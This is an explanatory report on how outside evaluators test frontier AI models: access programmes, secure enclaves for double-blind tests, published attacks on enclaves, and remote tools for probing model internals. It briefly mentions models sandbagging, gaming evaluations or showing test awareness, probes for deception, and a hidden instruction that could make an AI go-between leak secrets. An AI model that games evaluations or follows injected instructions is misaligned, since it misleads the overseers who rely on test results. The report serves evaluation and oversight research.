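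Harrington and Vermeulen propose a fast-track appeal for researchers, which would shorten suspensions. But evaluators with only a few days before release could still lose most of their testing time, so it is better to prevent the ban. At a public event at the 2023 DEF CON hacking conference, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Cohere supplied special test APIs with high rate limits and no bans for forbidden prompts. More than 2,200 people took part. The organisers limited the risk by using secure laptops and setting up a process for reporting vulnerabilities.

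An evaluation API could work the same way for a few vetted people. Automatic alarms would stay on, but they would go to someone at the developer who knows about the test and can call the evaluator before cutting off access.

### Reporting findings and closing access

Suppose the model writes a working attack on widely used software during an evaluation. Hurel and colleagues recommend that the contract require the evaluator to tell the developer about such a capability within a set number of hours. They also recommend coordinated disclosure, a common practice in computer security in which the finder reports a flaw privately and the parties agree on when to make it public.

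Reporting a successful attack quickly gives the developer time to strengthen its safeguards. But if the developer retrains the model partway through the evaluation, the evaluator may end up testing a different model. Freezing the tested version until the evaluation ends prevents this. The evaluator can also repeat the attack on the repaired version.

The logins should expire automatically when the four weeks are over. This is the simplest protection against forgotten accounts because nobody has to remember to close them. Hurel and colleagues add a checklist for ending access and a search for dormant accounts. The contract needs a quick way to extend the expiry date, since a crashed test run or a late change to the model may leave work unfinished.

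Deleting transcripts protects against leaks of dangerous answers and the developer's secrets, but it also destroys the evidence an evaluator would need if the developer later disputed a finding. Hurel and colleagues recommend both deletion requirements and policies on how long evaluators keep transcripts. A sensible contract could require the evaluator to delete hazardous answers soon after handing them over, and allow it to keep scores and harmless transcripts for an agreed period.

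### What makes access streamlined

Security measures take staff time, and Charnock and colleagues warn that developers may not have enough people with the right experience. To reduce the work, they suggest that the parties follow a common standard instead of negotiating every term, and that the developer appoint a named liaison to coordinate the evaluation. An evaluator that tests several models a year could sign the general terms once and add a page for each new test.

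Good technical documentation also saves time. An evaluator needs the exact name of each model, the settings that change its safeguards and the meaning of every error message. When the developer freezes a version for testing, the version number should cover everything between the user and the model, including filters, which can change while the model stays the same. Harrington and Vermeulen give the example of image generators from OpenAI and Google that added words to users' prompts to make pictures of people more diverse. A researcher who didn't know this could attribute the effect to the model.

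Compatibility with common test software matters for a similar reason. Inspect, a free testing framework from the UK's AI Security Institute, lets evaluators write a test once and run it on models from different developers. If an evaluation API uses an unusual format, someone has to write a connector and check that it works. If the connector dropped the Daybreak setting from requests to GPT-6.1 Terra, evaluators would be testing the model with its standard safeguards, and they might not notice the mistake from the results.

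### Researcher-access programmes since 2024

When Harrington and Vermeulen completed their mapping in August 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere had schemes that gave researchers free API credits, but Google had none. Anthropic also donated credits to a US government research programme, but not for evaluations of its own model, Claude. OpenAI and Anthropic still run their schemes, and OpenAI has added Daybreak.

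| | OpenAI's researcher scheme | Anthropic's researcher scheme | OpenAI's Daybreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Responsible use, risks and social effects of AI | AI safety and alignment | Authorised defensive security work |
| Models | Public models | Public models | Public models, plus specialised cyber models in Red |
| Safeguards | Standard | Standard | Fewer refusals on approved models |
| Review of applications | Four times a year | First Monday of each month | Case by case, after identity or business checks |

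OpenAI offers researchers up to $1,000 in credits, valid for a year, according to its *Researcher Access Program FAQ*. In 2024 OpenAI processed applications in four to six weeks. It now reviews them once a quarter, and successful applicants should expect their credits four to six weeks after the review. Someone who applies in early April could wait about four months, by which time OpenAI may have released a newer model. Researchers can ask for higher rate limits. If OpenAI suspends their account, they have to appeal through its help centre, so they still lack the fast-track appeal that Harrington and Vermeulen recommended.

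Anthropic's scheme has barely changed since the mapping. It still provides $1,000, with more in rare cases, and excludes fine-tuning and unreleased models. Before revising the scheme in July 2024, Anthropic asked researchers to send an email and promised to contact them within a few business days, according to its *How can I access the Claude API for alignment research purposes*. It now sometimes receives thousands of applications in a week and doesn't reply to unsuccessful ones. Through a separate form, Anthropic gives some researchers access to retired models, which helps them repeat older tests.

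These schemes make research on public models cheaper, but they don't provide most of what a dangerous-capability test needs. Anthropic reserves unreleased models for "a very limited number of pre-deployment testing partnerships". The main outside evaluators depend on such private agreements, and Hurel and colleagues found in 2026 that decisions about access were still ad hoc.

### Trusted access

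The largest change since 2024 is that vetted outsiders can apply for models that refuse less. OpenAI began Trusted Access for Cyber, now called Daybreak, in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added levels with stricter checks, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. OpenAI wrote in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) that access "should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards". The Blue and Red tiers followed in August, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*.

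In November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to selected Red customers. The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating* reported that the company rated the model's risk "Critical", up from "High" for the previous cyber model. OpenAI was therefore willing to give outsiders controlled access to a model it considered exceptionally dangerous.

An evaluator could learn a lot from such a model, but Daybreak is a poor substitute for an evaluation programme. Customers may use it only for their own internal security work, which could exclude a company that sells testing to others. Hurel and colleagues also point out that it covers only cybersecurity. OpenAI's separate programme for biology, the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, still blocks answers associated with making weapons. An evaluator would need to see those answers to measure the danger.

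The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* summarises other outlets' reporting. It mentions security researchers who say the limits on Blue leave defenders at a disadvantage, because attackers can use open models with the safeguards removed.

According to the same summary, OpenAI says that thousands of security professionals take part in Daybreak. At that scale, the company already checks identities, issues restricted keys and adjusts safeguards for individual projects. This weakens the argument that developers lack the capacity to do the same for a few dozen evaluators. Unreleased and helpful-only models would need closer supervision than most Daybreak accounts, but far fewer people would use them.

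## How can developer and evaluator each keep their material secret?

The developer and the evaluator each need some information that the other wants to keep secret. Bucknall and colleagues argue that evaluators are less well protected in this mutual privacy problem. Most controls on an evaluation API protect the developer, while the evaluator's questions arrive on the developer's servers as readable text.

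Bucknall and colleagues found the same imbalance in proposals for better access. One would let evaluators run many kinds of analysis on a private model, but only after the developer had read and approved all the code. Others relied on zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a calculation is correct without revealing its secret inputs. These kept the model private but assumed that the developer could watch the whole audit. Bucknall and colleagues trace the imbalance to bargaining power. Outside tests were voluntary, so a developer that disliked an evaluator's terms could refuse. They also warn that a badly written legal duty could reverse the problem and put developers' models at risk.

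### Why leaked questions matter

Suppose a model can answer 60% of the questions on a test. If a fifth of the questions have leaked into its training data and it has memorised the answers, its score rises to 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 60% = 68%, and nobody who sees only the score can tell that 8 of those points come from memory.

Leaks of this kind are common. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Xu and colleagues that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in about half of 31 models, and another by Schaeffer and colleagues that found score inflation grows with the amount of leaked material and the size of the model. Neither study shows that an evaluation API leaked anything, since a published test can reach the training data through the internet. Private questions could enter the training data if a developer logged them and later trained on the logs,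 perhaps by accident.

A developer can also prepare for a test without training on its questions. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of an evaluator who measures a classifier's true positive rate, the share of relevant cases it catches. A developer who knew this could raise that rate while letting other measures of performance get worse. In the extreme case, a safety filter that blocked every request would catch all the harmful ones but be useless. Similarly, a developer who knew the topics of a safety test could neglect other topics and train its model to refuse the tested ones.

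### Whom each arrangement requires the parties to trust

Several methods hide the evaluator's questions from the developer without giving the evaluator the model's weights. They differ mainly in whom the two sides have to trust.

| Arrangement | Who could read the questions | Whom the evaluator must trust | Whom the developer must trust with the weights | State of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-logging promise | The developer | The developer | Nobody outside the company | Available to some API customers |
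| Neutral third party | The third party | The third party | The third party | Proposed |
| Secure enclave | Nobody, if the protection holds | The chip makers, the cloud operator and whoever checked the software | The same | Pilots |
| Encrypted computation | Nobody, if the protection holds | The mathematics and the people who programmed it | The same | Too slow for large models |
| AI go-between | The go-between | The go-between and whoever runs it | The same, if it handles the weights | An idea |

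A developer's promise not to log the evaluator's prompts is the easiest safeguard to provide. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), a Google DeepMind announcement, says that such promises and strict contracts have long kept outsiders' test prompts confidential. Evaluators still have to trust the developer to keep its promise, and Bucknall and colleagues were unsure whether developers applied their zero-retention options to outside evaluations.

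A neutral third party could hold both the model and the questions, run the test and report the result. This needs no new technology, but Bucknall and colleagues expect it to be politically difficult because developers would have to give up some control. The third party would also become an attractive target for attackers. If it served several developers, one break-in could expose all their models.

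Encrypted computation would remove the need for a trusted host. In a toy example, the evaluator has a secret number, 5, and the developer has a secret weight, 3. The evaluator multiplies 5 by a random number, 7, and sends the developer 35. The developer multiplies 35 by 3 and returns 105. The evaluator divides 105 by 7 and gets 15, the product of the two secrets, without the developer seeing the 5.

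This trick works for multiplication but fails for steps such as softmax, because exp(7x) is not 7 × exp(x). Homomorphic encryption, a set of methods for computing on encrypted data, can handle more complicated calculations but takes much more computing time. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), it was not yet mature enough to run AI models at the necessary scale and speed. Even when the calculation is hidden, its result can give away secret information. In the toy example, the evaluator can divide 15 by 5 and learn that the weight is 3. The two sides therefore still have to agree on which results to release.

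An AI model could also act as a go-between. To check whether a developer's training data contains an evaluator's test questions, it could read both, report that 14 questions appear in some form, and then have its memory of everything else erased. Unlike a search program, it could recognise a reworded question. But someone has to run the go-between, so it would probably need an enclave anyway. It could also make mistakes, and a hidden instruction in one side's documents might cause it to reveal the other side's. If the developer supplied it, the evaluator would have to trust another of that company's models. Limiting it to short answers would reduce the damage, since a yes or no can leak very little.

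### How an enclave works

An enclave protects a customer who rents a computer without trusting its owner. The design in the paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic (Pattern Labs has since become Irregular) and the one that Trask and colleagues describe follow much the same steps:

1. The hardware isolates the program. The processor encrypts everything the program keeps in memory, using a key that it creates when the enclave starts and destroys when it stops. The computer's own operating system can't read this memory, and debugging tools don't work on it.
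2. Each layer of software measures the next before starting it. The measurement is a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character of the software.
3. The processor signs the hashes with a private key, which it derives from secrets burned into the chip at the factory. This signed statement is the attestation. The chip maker's certificates let anyone check that the signature came from a genuine chip.
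4. The developer and the evaluator each compare the hashes with those of the software they agreed to run. They also check that the attestation contains a random number they have just sent, so that nobody can reuse an old one.
5. If everything matches, each side releases the key to its own material. A key-management service can do this automatically by giving the key only to an enclave with the right attestation.
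6. The enclave decrypts the weights and the questions in its protected memory and runs the test.
7. It sends the agreed results to the agreed recipients and shuts down.

A common way to combine the measurements is to chain them:

M(k) = H(M(k−1) ‖ H(layer k))

H is the hash function, M(k) is the running fingerprint after layer k, and ‖ joins two pieces of data. Changing any layer changes every later fingerprint, so nobody can swap the operating system without changing the final value.

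A fingerprint helps only if the evaluator knows which software produces it. Trask and colleagues therefore call for reproducible builds, in which anyone who compiles the public source code gets an identical file. If even one person rebuilt the software and got a different fingerprint, they could reveal that the software had been swapped. Without reproducible builds, the evaluator knows that the enclave is running one fixed program, but not what the program does.

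Large models also need a graphics processor (GPU), which is a separate chip. Some GPUs, including Nvidia's H100, have their own protected mode. In this mode, the main processor and the GPU exchange the weights and questions in encrypted form.

### Two parties with secret code

The classic example of two parties computing on their secrets is the millionaires' problem. Two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their fortunes. They can agree on a short public program, check that an enclave is running it, and each upload the size of their fortune. The program outputs who is richer and deletes everything else.

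An AI evaluation is harder because the code itself may be secret. The developer's code for running the model can reveal the model's design, and the evaluator's code can reveal how it scores the answers. If neither side may read the other's code, neither can be sure that the other's code won't copy its own material out of the enclave.

Trask and colleagues propose hiding only part of the code and limiting what the hidden part can do. Even a valuable model design consists of elementary operations, such as adding and multiplying tables of numbers, that are available in public software and cannot send a file over a network. A developer can therefore black out the lines that show which operations the model uses and in what order. A tool called syft-restrict checks that the hidden lines use only approved operations, and the evaluator reads the rest of the code.

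This checking works alongside PySyft, open-source software from the nonprofit OpenMined. PySyft passes code and confidential files between the parties and the enclave, records approvals, and starts the test only after both sides have agreed. It also lets each side publish a mock version of its material, so an evaluator can write its test against a fake model that accepts the same requests as the real one, without seeing the real weights.

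### The 2024 pilot with public stand-ins

OpenMined first tried the method with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes the trial. Neither side risked real secrets. GPT-2, an old public language model, stood in for Anthropic's private models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, stood in for the institute's confidential questions.

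Each organisation kept its material on its own servers. The enclave ran on an AMD processor and an Nvidia H100 in Microsoft's Azure cloud. A researcher wrote the evaluation code using mock data, and staff at both organisations read and approved it. The enclave fetched the real files over encrypted connections. Only the researcher who started the test received the results.

The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Transferring the files, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds. People spent the other 27 minutes or so preparing and approving the computation. The trial was too small to show how fast a realistic test would run, but it showed that two organisations could agree on a test and carry it out. Participants found the security details hard to follow and wanted something as simple as the lock icon in a web browser.

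The evaluator's side could see the model's full design, though not its weights. This was harmless with GPT-2, but the developer of a current model would object. Bucknall and colleagues also pointed out that the trial covered only a benchmark (a fixed set of questions), not deeper kinds of evaluation.

### The 2026 tests of a Google model

In August 2026, Google DeepMind and its partners announced the first such tests with real secrets on both sides. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the earlier pilot had not reached this central goal. Medical researchers had already used enclaves to protect models and data when evaluating encrypted imaging models on Google's cloud.

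The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models. AVERI tested it first, with prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. The prompts came from a reserve set that no model had ever processed. They covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive hazards, as well as cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran its own private prompts to try to draw out content harmful in Singapore's context.

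Both tests ran on Google Cloud. For AVERI's test, Google streamed the weights into an enclave with an Intel processor and a single H100. AVERI encrypted the prompts and decrypted the model's replies, which its own staff graded. Isaac and colleagues say that the evaluators couldn't see the weights and that Google couldn't see the prompts. OpenMined adds that Google couldn't see the replies either.

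The technical report by Trask and colleagues gives no number of prompts, no scores and no costs. It puts the computing overhead at under 5%, but that figure comes from an earlier Nvidia publication, not from the pilot. Staff of Google and OpenMined wrote the report together with the evaluators, so it isn't an independent assessment of the system. It does, however, name three weaknesses:

- The team could not rebuild Gemini's software using only public components, because the engineering would have taken too much work. AVERI therefore couldn't inspect all the code, and the approved list didn't cover all of it. AVERI knew this and accepted it.
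- Google publishes the source code and expected fingerprints of the enclave's operating system, and outsiders have checked how Google builds it. But nobody else can reproduce an individual build, because each one requires Google's private signing keys.
- Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

The pilot also did not solve the problem of model size. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes up 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 GPU has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would need at least 13 GPUs. The 2024 pilot report warns that in a large cluster, the timing of messages between GPUs could reveal details of the model. Trask and colleagues say their next step is larger clusters.

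### When the developer also runs the cloud

The usual argument for enclaves depends on the cloud operator being an outsider. Trask and colleagues write that the operator and the chip maker would have to collude to break the protection, and that a customer can feel safe if this seems unlikely. But in the Gemini tests, the cloud operator and the developer were part of the same company. Google owned the machines, verified the attestation and supplied code that the evaluator couldn't read.

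The most important limitation is that AVERI had not read the code that handled its prompts. Pattern Labs and Anthropic explain that the owner of the data should be able to audit where the data goes inside the enclave. Otherwise the data may still be safe, but its owner has to trust the model's owner as well as the cloud operator, as AVERI had to. Even a perfect attestation would have proved only which program was running, not that the program kept the prompts secret.

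The pilot therefore made it much harder for Google to see the prompts by ordinary means, but it did not prove that Google could not see them. On a normal API, prompts can end up in a log because someone forgot to change a setting. In the pilot, someone at Google would probably have had to build the leak into the software or interfere with the enclave on purpose. This is useful because accidents are a large part of the problem. But it protects less against a developer determined to cheat, which is the case where an evaluator most needs protection.

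Hosting the enclave on another company's cloud would help. In the 2024 pilot, it ran on a cloud that neither party owned, and Microsoft and Nvidia provided the attestation services. Anyone both sides trust can run such a service. Google would have to put Gemini's weights on another company's machines and move software that it built for its own systems. If that is too demanding, an independent body could at least verify the attestation and inspect the hidden code under a secrecy agreement. The evaluator would then have to trust a third party, but that party wouldn't need to see the weights or the questions.

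Whoever starts the enclave has only one special power over it, the ability to turn it off. A developer that hosts the test could therefore stop it at any time, but it couldn't easily stop only the tests that were going badly, because it wouldn't see the replies.

### What the code and the results reveal

Even if the questions stay secret, the developer learns something about the test when it approves the evaluator's code. The code may show how many questions there are, how many times the model answers each one and what counts as a failure. A line that searches the replies for the names of certain chemicals would give away part of the test. The evaluator can black out such lines, but only if they use operations on the approved list. Code that calls another company's model to grade the answers would need a network connection, so the evaluator couldn't black it out.

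AVERI avoided much of this by grading the replies itself, outside the enclave. Its code probably had to do little more than submit the prompts and return the answers. But grading outside the enclave releases much more of the model's output. A pass rate rounded to a whole percentage has 101 possible values, while a thousand full replies might contain hazardous instructions or useful material for distillation. If the grading happens inside the enclave, only a score has to leave, but the developer may learn how the evaluator calculates it. Releasing the replies added little risk for Flash-Lite, which was already available to customers, but it would be riskier for a helpful-only version of a leading model.

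Such a model would also make it more dangerous that the developer can't read the prompts. The developer couldn't check that the evaluator was keeping to the agreed limits, so an evaluator's employee could use the test to ask for help with a weapon. The approved code could limit the number and length of the replies, and run the developer's safety classifier inside the enclave to count suspicious requests without revealing them. But many questions in a weapons test would look suspicious, so the count would be hard to interpret.

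Like other forms of prior approval, code review slows exploratory work. The parties may be able to approve the code once if only the questions change, but each change to the code could require another half-hour call like the one in the 2024 pilot, and legal and security teams could take far longer. Trask and colleagues now consider legal agreements and code review, not computing costs, the main bottleneck.

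Enclaves work best for a fixed set of questions. A hacking exercise in which the model uses tools for hundreds of steps would need a whole simulated network inside the protected area. Evaluators could in principle run white-box analyses in an enclave, but the Gemini tests used only prompts and replies.

### Attacks on enclaves

An enclave's guarantee depends on the secrets in the chip. In October 2025 two groups of university researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat the protection. One group, which included researchers at KU Leuven, broke protections on Intel and AMD processors with older memory, using a device that cost about $50. The other, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, attacked newer memory for under $1,000. It extracted keys that processors use to sign attestations, and showed that an attacker could use them to undermine the attestation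 of Nvidia's protected GPUs as well. That attack, known as TEE.fail, required administrator control of the machine in addition to physical access.

The second result is directly relevant to the Gemini pilot because the attack worked against Intel TDX, which protected the pilot's main processor. An attacker with a stolen signing key could make an unprotected computer look like a genuine enclave. An evaluator would check the attestation, find nothing wrong and send its questions to a machine whose owner could read them.

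Intel and AMD replied that their products don't promise to resist physical attacks of this kind. For most customers that is a reasonable limit, since a thief would have to get into a guarded data centre. But a cloud operator has both physical access and administrator control, so the attacks weaken Trask and colleagues' argument that the operator would need the chip maker's help. When the developer runs the cloud, the company with the most interest in the questions also has the access the attack requires. Nothing suggests that Google did this, and a cloud company caught doing it would lose far more than it could gain from a set of test prompts.

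The weights are at greater risk because they are worth much more. If an evaluator hosted the enclave, the weights would be only as safe as the evaluator's server room, which a well-funded spy agency might find easier to break into than a developer's data centre. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a RAND report on protecting weights from such attackers. It recommends enclaves for the most dangerous models, but only if the enclaves are protected against physical attacks.

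Some attacks need no physical access. In January 2026 researchers at CISPA, a German security institute, published StackWarp, a flaw in AMD processors that let someone who controlled the host computer interfere with a protected program. AMD issued a fix, and the flaw didn't affect Intel processors like the one in the Gemini pilot, but the 2024 pilot used AMD's technology. Attestations can include the version of the chip's internal software, so an evaluator can refuse a machine without the latest fixes.

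Mistakes in the surrounding software may be a more common problem than broken chips. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes an audit of a system that lets Meta's AI summarise private messages in an enclave. The system uses AMD processors and Nvidia GPUs, as the 2024 pilot did. The auditors found 28 issues, including eight that might have let an attacker bypass the privacy guarantees. The audit caught faults that Meta had missed, in time to correct them. Trask and colleagues describe no comparable audit of the Gemini pilot. An evaluator with a very sensitive test should ask for an audit before relying on the enclave.

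### When a secret test is a poor test

Secrecy keeps a test out of the training data, but it also prevents critics from examining it. Truong, Wang and colleagues note in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that private benchmarks have their own trust problems. Someone will probably notice an ambiguous question or a wrong answer key on a public test, but a developer who gets a bad score on a private test may be unable to see that the test was at fault. The public may also trust a good score from a private test that was too easy.

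An enclave can't stop a developer from choosing its best result to publish either. Trask and colleagues mention a leading company that tested 27 private versions of its model on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, and then published the top scorer. If 27 versions are equally good and their scores vary only by chance, with a standard error of 1.5 points, the best will score about 3 points too high on average. The company can do this without seeing any questions, as long as it learns the scores. The evaluator can prevent it by limiting the number of versions and publishing every result.

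To address the objection to secret tests, Bucknall and colleagues suggest that an accreditation body could assess evaluators, which would give the public a reason to trust tests it can't see. They also suggest more openness on subjects where a leak would do little harm. For example, evaluators could publish many of the questions from a test of political bias, but not from a test of bioweapons knowledge.

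Evaluators can also make a secret test easier to check afterwards. Before the test, they can publish a hash of the whole question set. When they retire the questions, they publish them so that anyone can confirm they match the hash and look for errors. If the questions are too dangerous to publish, a government body with the right experts could check them instead.

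## How can evaluators study internals and training data without holding them?

The enclave tests of Google's Gemini model used only prompts and replies. Evaluators looking for sandbagging or unspoken test awareness also want to read and change a model's activations. Remote white-box access lets them do this while the weights stay with the developer. The evaluator sends a description of an analysis, and the developer's computers run it while the model processes a text and return only the result.

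Suppose the model's hidden vector at some point is h = (2, 1), as in the toy model used earlier to explain logits, and the evaluator has a probe for deception with the weights w = (1, −3). The developer's computer works out

score = w · h = 1 × 2 + (−3) × 1 = −1

and returns −1. The evaluator now has the probe's reading but hasn't seen the vector. A real probe has thousands of numbers instead of two, but the calculation is the same.

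Evaluators can study training data in a similar way. They send a search query and get back a count or a summary instead of the documents.

### Sending an experiment to the model

The tools for this kind of work come from research on open-weight models. Anyone can download the weights of these models, but a researcher also needs a computer large enough to run them. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 184 interpretability papers. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6% still studied weak models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a common test of general knowledge.

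Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues built two tools to close this gap. NNsight is free software for writing experiments. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which the US National Science Foundation supports, is a service that runs those experiments on large models it has already loaded.

In one example, a researcher gives Meta's Llama 3.1 8B the prompt "The truth is the" and sets three neurons in one layer to 10. This change makes the model produce "lie" instead of "truth".

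The experiment takes three lines of NNsight code. Before running them, the software records them as an intervention graph, a map of the operations and the points where they connect to the model. Some connections carry a value out of the model into the experiment, and others carry a changed value back in. The graph can't contain a loop. For example, an experiment can't use a value from layer 20 to change layer 10 in the same pass, because layer 10 has already finished.

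NNsight then sends the graph to NDIF as a small text file. NDIF runs the researcher's operations between the model's own on its server and returns only the values the researcher marked with the command `.save()`.

This design is faster as well as more private. An older system called Petals sends the model's hidden vectors to the researcher's computer, which changes them and sends them back. NDIF was significantly faster in a test that swapped activations between texts, because it made the changes and calculated the result on the server. For models of 3 billion parameters or more, NDIF also saved time compared with loading the model on a rented machine.

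Anthropic built a similar system, Garçon, for its own researchers. Garçon runs whatever code a researcher sends, so each user needs a separate copy of the model to keep one person's code from interfering with another's. NDIF accepts only a graph of known operations, so many people can share one copy. A developer could also check such a graph automatically before running it, which is much harder with free-form code.

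NDIF serves only open-weight models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say that companies could adopt the design for closed models, which is probably right, but parts of it would have to change. NDIF gives users a copy of the model's parameters, which protects the shared model from damage but doesn't hide the weights, since they are already public. Users also download the model's structure without its weights, and a developer may consider that structure a trade secret. Trask and colleagues' next steps for PySyft include a form of delayed execution that hides the architecture. The developer would also have to restrict what `.save()` can return.

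### Hooks in a fast engine

Companies usually serve language models through an inference engine, software that handles many requests at once and uses chips efficiently. vLLM is a popular free engine, but it normally gives users no access to a model's internals. In 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute released vllm-lens, a plug-in that adds this access.

The plug-in uses hooks, which are small pieces of code that each attach to one point in the model. Each time the computation reaches that point, the hook runs and can copy the numbers there or change them before the next layer uses them. The hooks in vllm-lens attach to the residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer reads and adds its output to.

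An evaluator uses the plug-in by adding a setting to an ordinary request, as the examples on PyPI's *vLLM-lens* page show. One setting lists the layers whose activations the evaluator wants. Another supplies a steering vector and specifies which layers to change, how strongly, and at which positions in the text. The plug-in returns any requested activations along with the model's reply.

vLLM processes tokens from several users' requests together, so the plug-in has to keep track of which tokens belong to whom. If one evaluator asks for steering, the hook changes only the part of the batch that came from that request. An evaluator can therefore steer some samples, run probes on others and question the model normally in the rest, all at the same time.

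The institute's announcement, *vLLM-Lens*, reports tests on models of up to a trillion parameters. Running three lie-detection probes over 371 samples took 4 minutes and 26 seconds on Kimi K2.5, the largest model, with 16 H100 chips. With a smaller model on one chip, the plug-in was 8 to 45 times as fast as the alternatives. However, the institute had tuned the plug-in on the same computers it used for the comparison, and a newer version of NNsight was roughly as fast on a single chip.

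Being able to work with very large models matters because small ones may not show the same problems. The announcement cites a study that found evaluation gaming in GLM-5 and evaluation awareness in Kimi K2.5, but not in smaller models.

The plug-in is fast because it does less than NNsight. It can't run the "truth" and "lie" experiment without extra code, because those three neurons are inside a layer, not on the residual stream. *vLLM Hook v0* (Ko and Chen, 2026) describes another plug-in from IBM for the same engine, which can also use attention patterns to detect malicious prompts.

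Neither vllm-lens nor NNsight was designed to keep a model secret from the person studying it. An evaluator who requests activations through vllm-lens receives the raw numbers, so a developer would have to adapt it to return only probe scores.

### A design for closed models

*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) examines how outsiders could study a closed model remotely without exposing it. It covers threats to such an evaluation, tools for protecting inputs and outputs, and limits on outgoing connection speed. Tlaie and Farrell were unsure whether enclaves could handle models with billions of parameters.

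*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* (2026) combines these ideas in one design with three parts:

- An Evaluation Instrumentation Interface defines which measurements an evaluator can request. It returns the results of an analysis without revealing the weights.
- An enclave runs the model and the analysis together, so that neither side can read the other's material.
- An egress pipeline checks everything that leaves the enclave and limits how much an evaluator could extract.

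A white paper from Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank where Farrell worked, gives a more concrete list of functions. Its interface would let evaluators capture activations, steer the model, obtain gradients with respect to the input and see the model's expert routing (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026, *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*). Many large models contain groups of neurons called experts and use only a few of them for each token. The routing shows which experts handled which parts of a text.

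A standard interface would let the developer study the risks of each function in advance instead of reviewing new code every time. But an evaluator who invents a new method would have to wait for someone to add it to the interface, or ask the developer to approve custom code.

The design has three deployment options that differ in who must trust whom, in the hope that more developers will find one acceptable. As in the earlier enclave pilots, it matters a lot whether the developer, the evaluator or a third party hosts the machine, because the host has physical access to the chips.

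Who controls which results leave the enclave matters as much as who hosts it. If the developer's staff approve each result before release, they can hold back embarrassing findings and learn what the evaluator was testing. The two sides can mostly avoid both problems by agreeing beforehand on the format and size of the results. A program inside the enclave then checks only those properties and signs the output, so that nobody can alter it later without detection.

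The parts of this design are at different stages:

| Part | What exists | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Remote experiments | NDIF, for open-weight models | A service for outsiders on a closed model |
| Hooks in a fast engine | vllm-lens, tested on up to a trillion parameters | Functions beyond the residual stream |
| Enclave for a very large model | A test with hooks on GLM-5.1, an open-weight model | The same test with secret weights |
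| Instrumentation interface | A design | A full implementation and tests |
| Access and egress controls | A demonstration by Pour Demain | Evidence that they stop a determined attacker |

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* calls the enclave technology ready for production. That is fair for its speed and capacity, but the physical attacks published in 2025 are a good reason to be cautious about its security. The paper also proposes a pilot facility. *A Blueprint for a Secure EU AI Audit Ecosystem* recommends starting with voluntary pilots, and OpenMined's *Enabling Better AI Audits with Privacy‑Enhancing Technologies* (2026) announced a proposal for a European pilot. Tlaie moved from Pour Demain to OpenMined in September 2026 to lead its work on AI audits, so several of these proposals come from the same small circle of people.

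### The cost of using hooks in an enclave

Pour Demain used eight Nvidia H200 chips to test vllm-lens in an enclave on GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters. The test largely settled the doubt about model size that Tlaie and Farrell had raised the year before. In June 2026, McCann-Sayles and Verma, whose company Tinfoil supplied the enclave software, reported a measured overhead of 33–38% with hooks, compared with about 5–7% for ordinary inference in an enclave.

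In the table, GLM-5.1's overhead was 33.4% with hooks and 6.7% without. A second set of results, from a run with an unnamed model, shows where the extra time came from.

| Set-up | Enclave off | Enclave on | Overhead | GLM-5.1's overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary vLLM | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% | 6.7% |
| vLLM in eager mode, no hooks | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% | – |
| vLLM in eager mode, with hooks | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% | 33.4% |

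Most of the difference comes from eager mode, in which the main processor sends the graphics chip hundreds of separate instructions to produce each token. vLLM normally saves time by recording the whole sequence of instructions once and replaying it with a single instruction, a technique called CUDA Graphs. A replay never runs the Python code in a hook, so vllm-lens turns the recording off and uses eager mode instead.

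An enclave slows each of these instructions. Verma and Drean (2026) explain in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* that calculations inside the graphics chip run at full speed, but everything that passes between the two processors has to go through an encrypted staging area. The delay is small with one instruction per token but adds up with hundreds. In the unnamed run, the enclave added about 0.05 seconds to ordinary inference and about 0.5 seconds in eager mode. Hooks added little beyond that.

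The percentages don't include the larger slowdown from eager mode, which made the run about 3.6 times as long even without an enclave. With both the hooks and the enclave, the run took 4.9 times as long as with ordinary vLLM. The institute's own test found vllm-lens only about 20% slower than plain vLLM. That test generated 1,000 replies and could process many at once, so each instruction probably did much more work. An evaluator can therefore save a lot of time by running samples in large batches.

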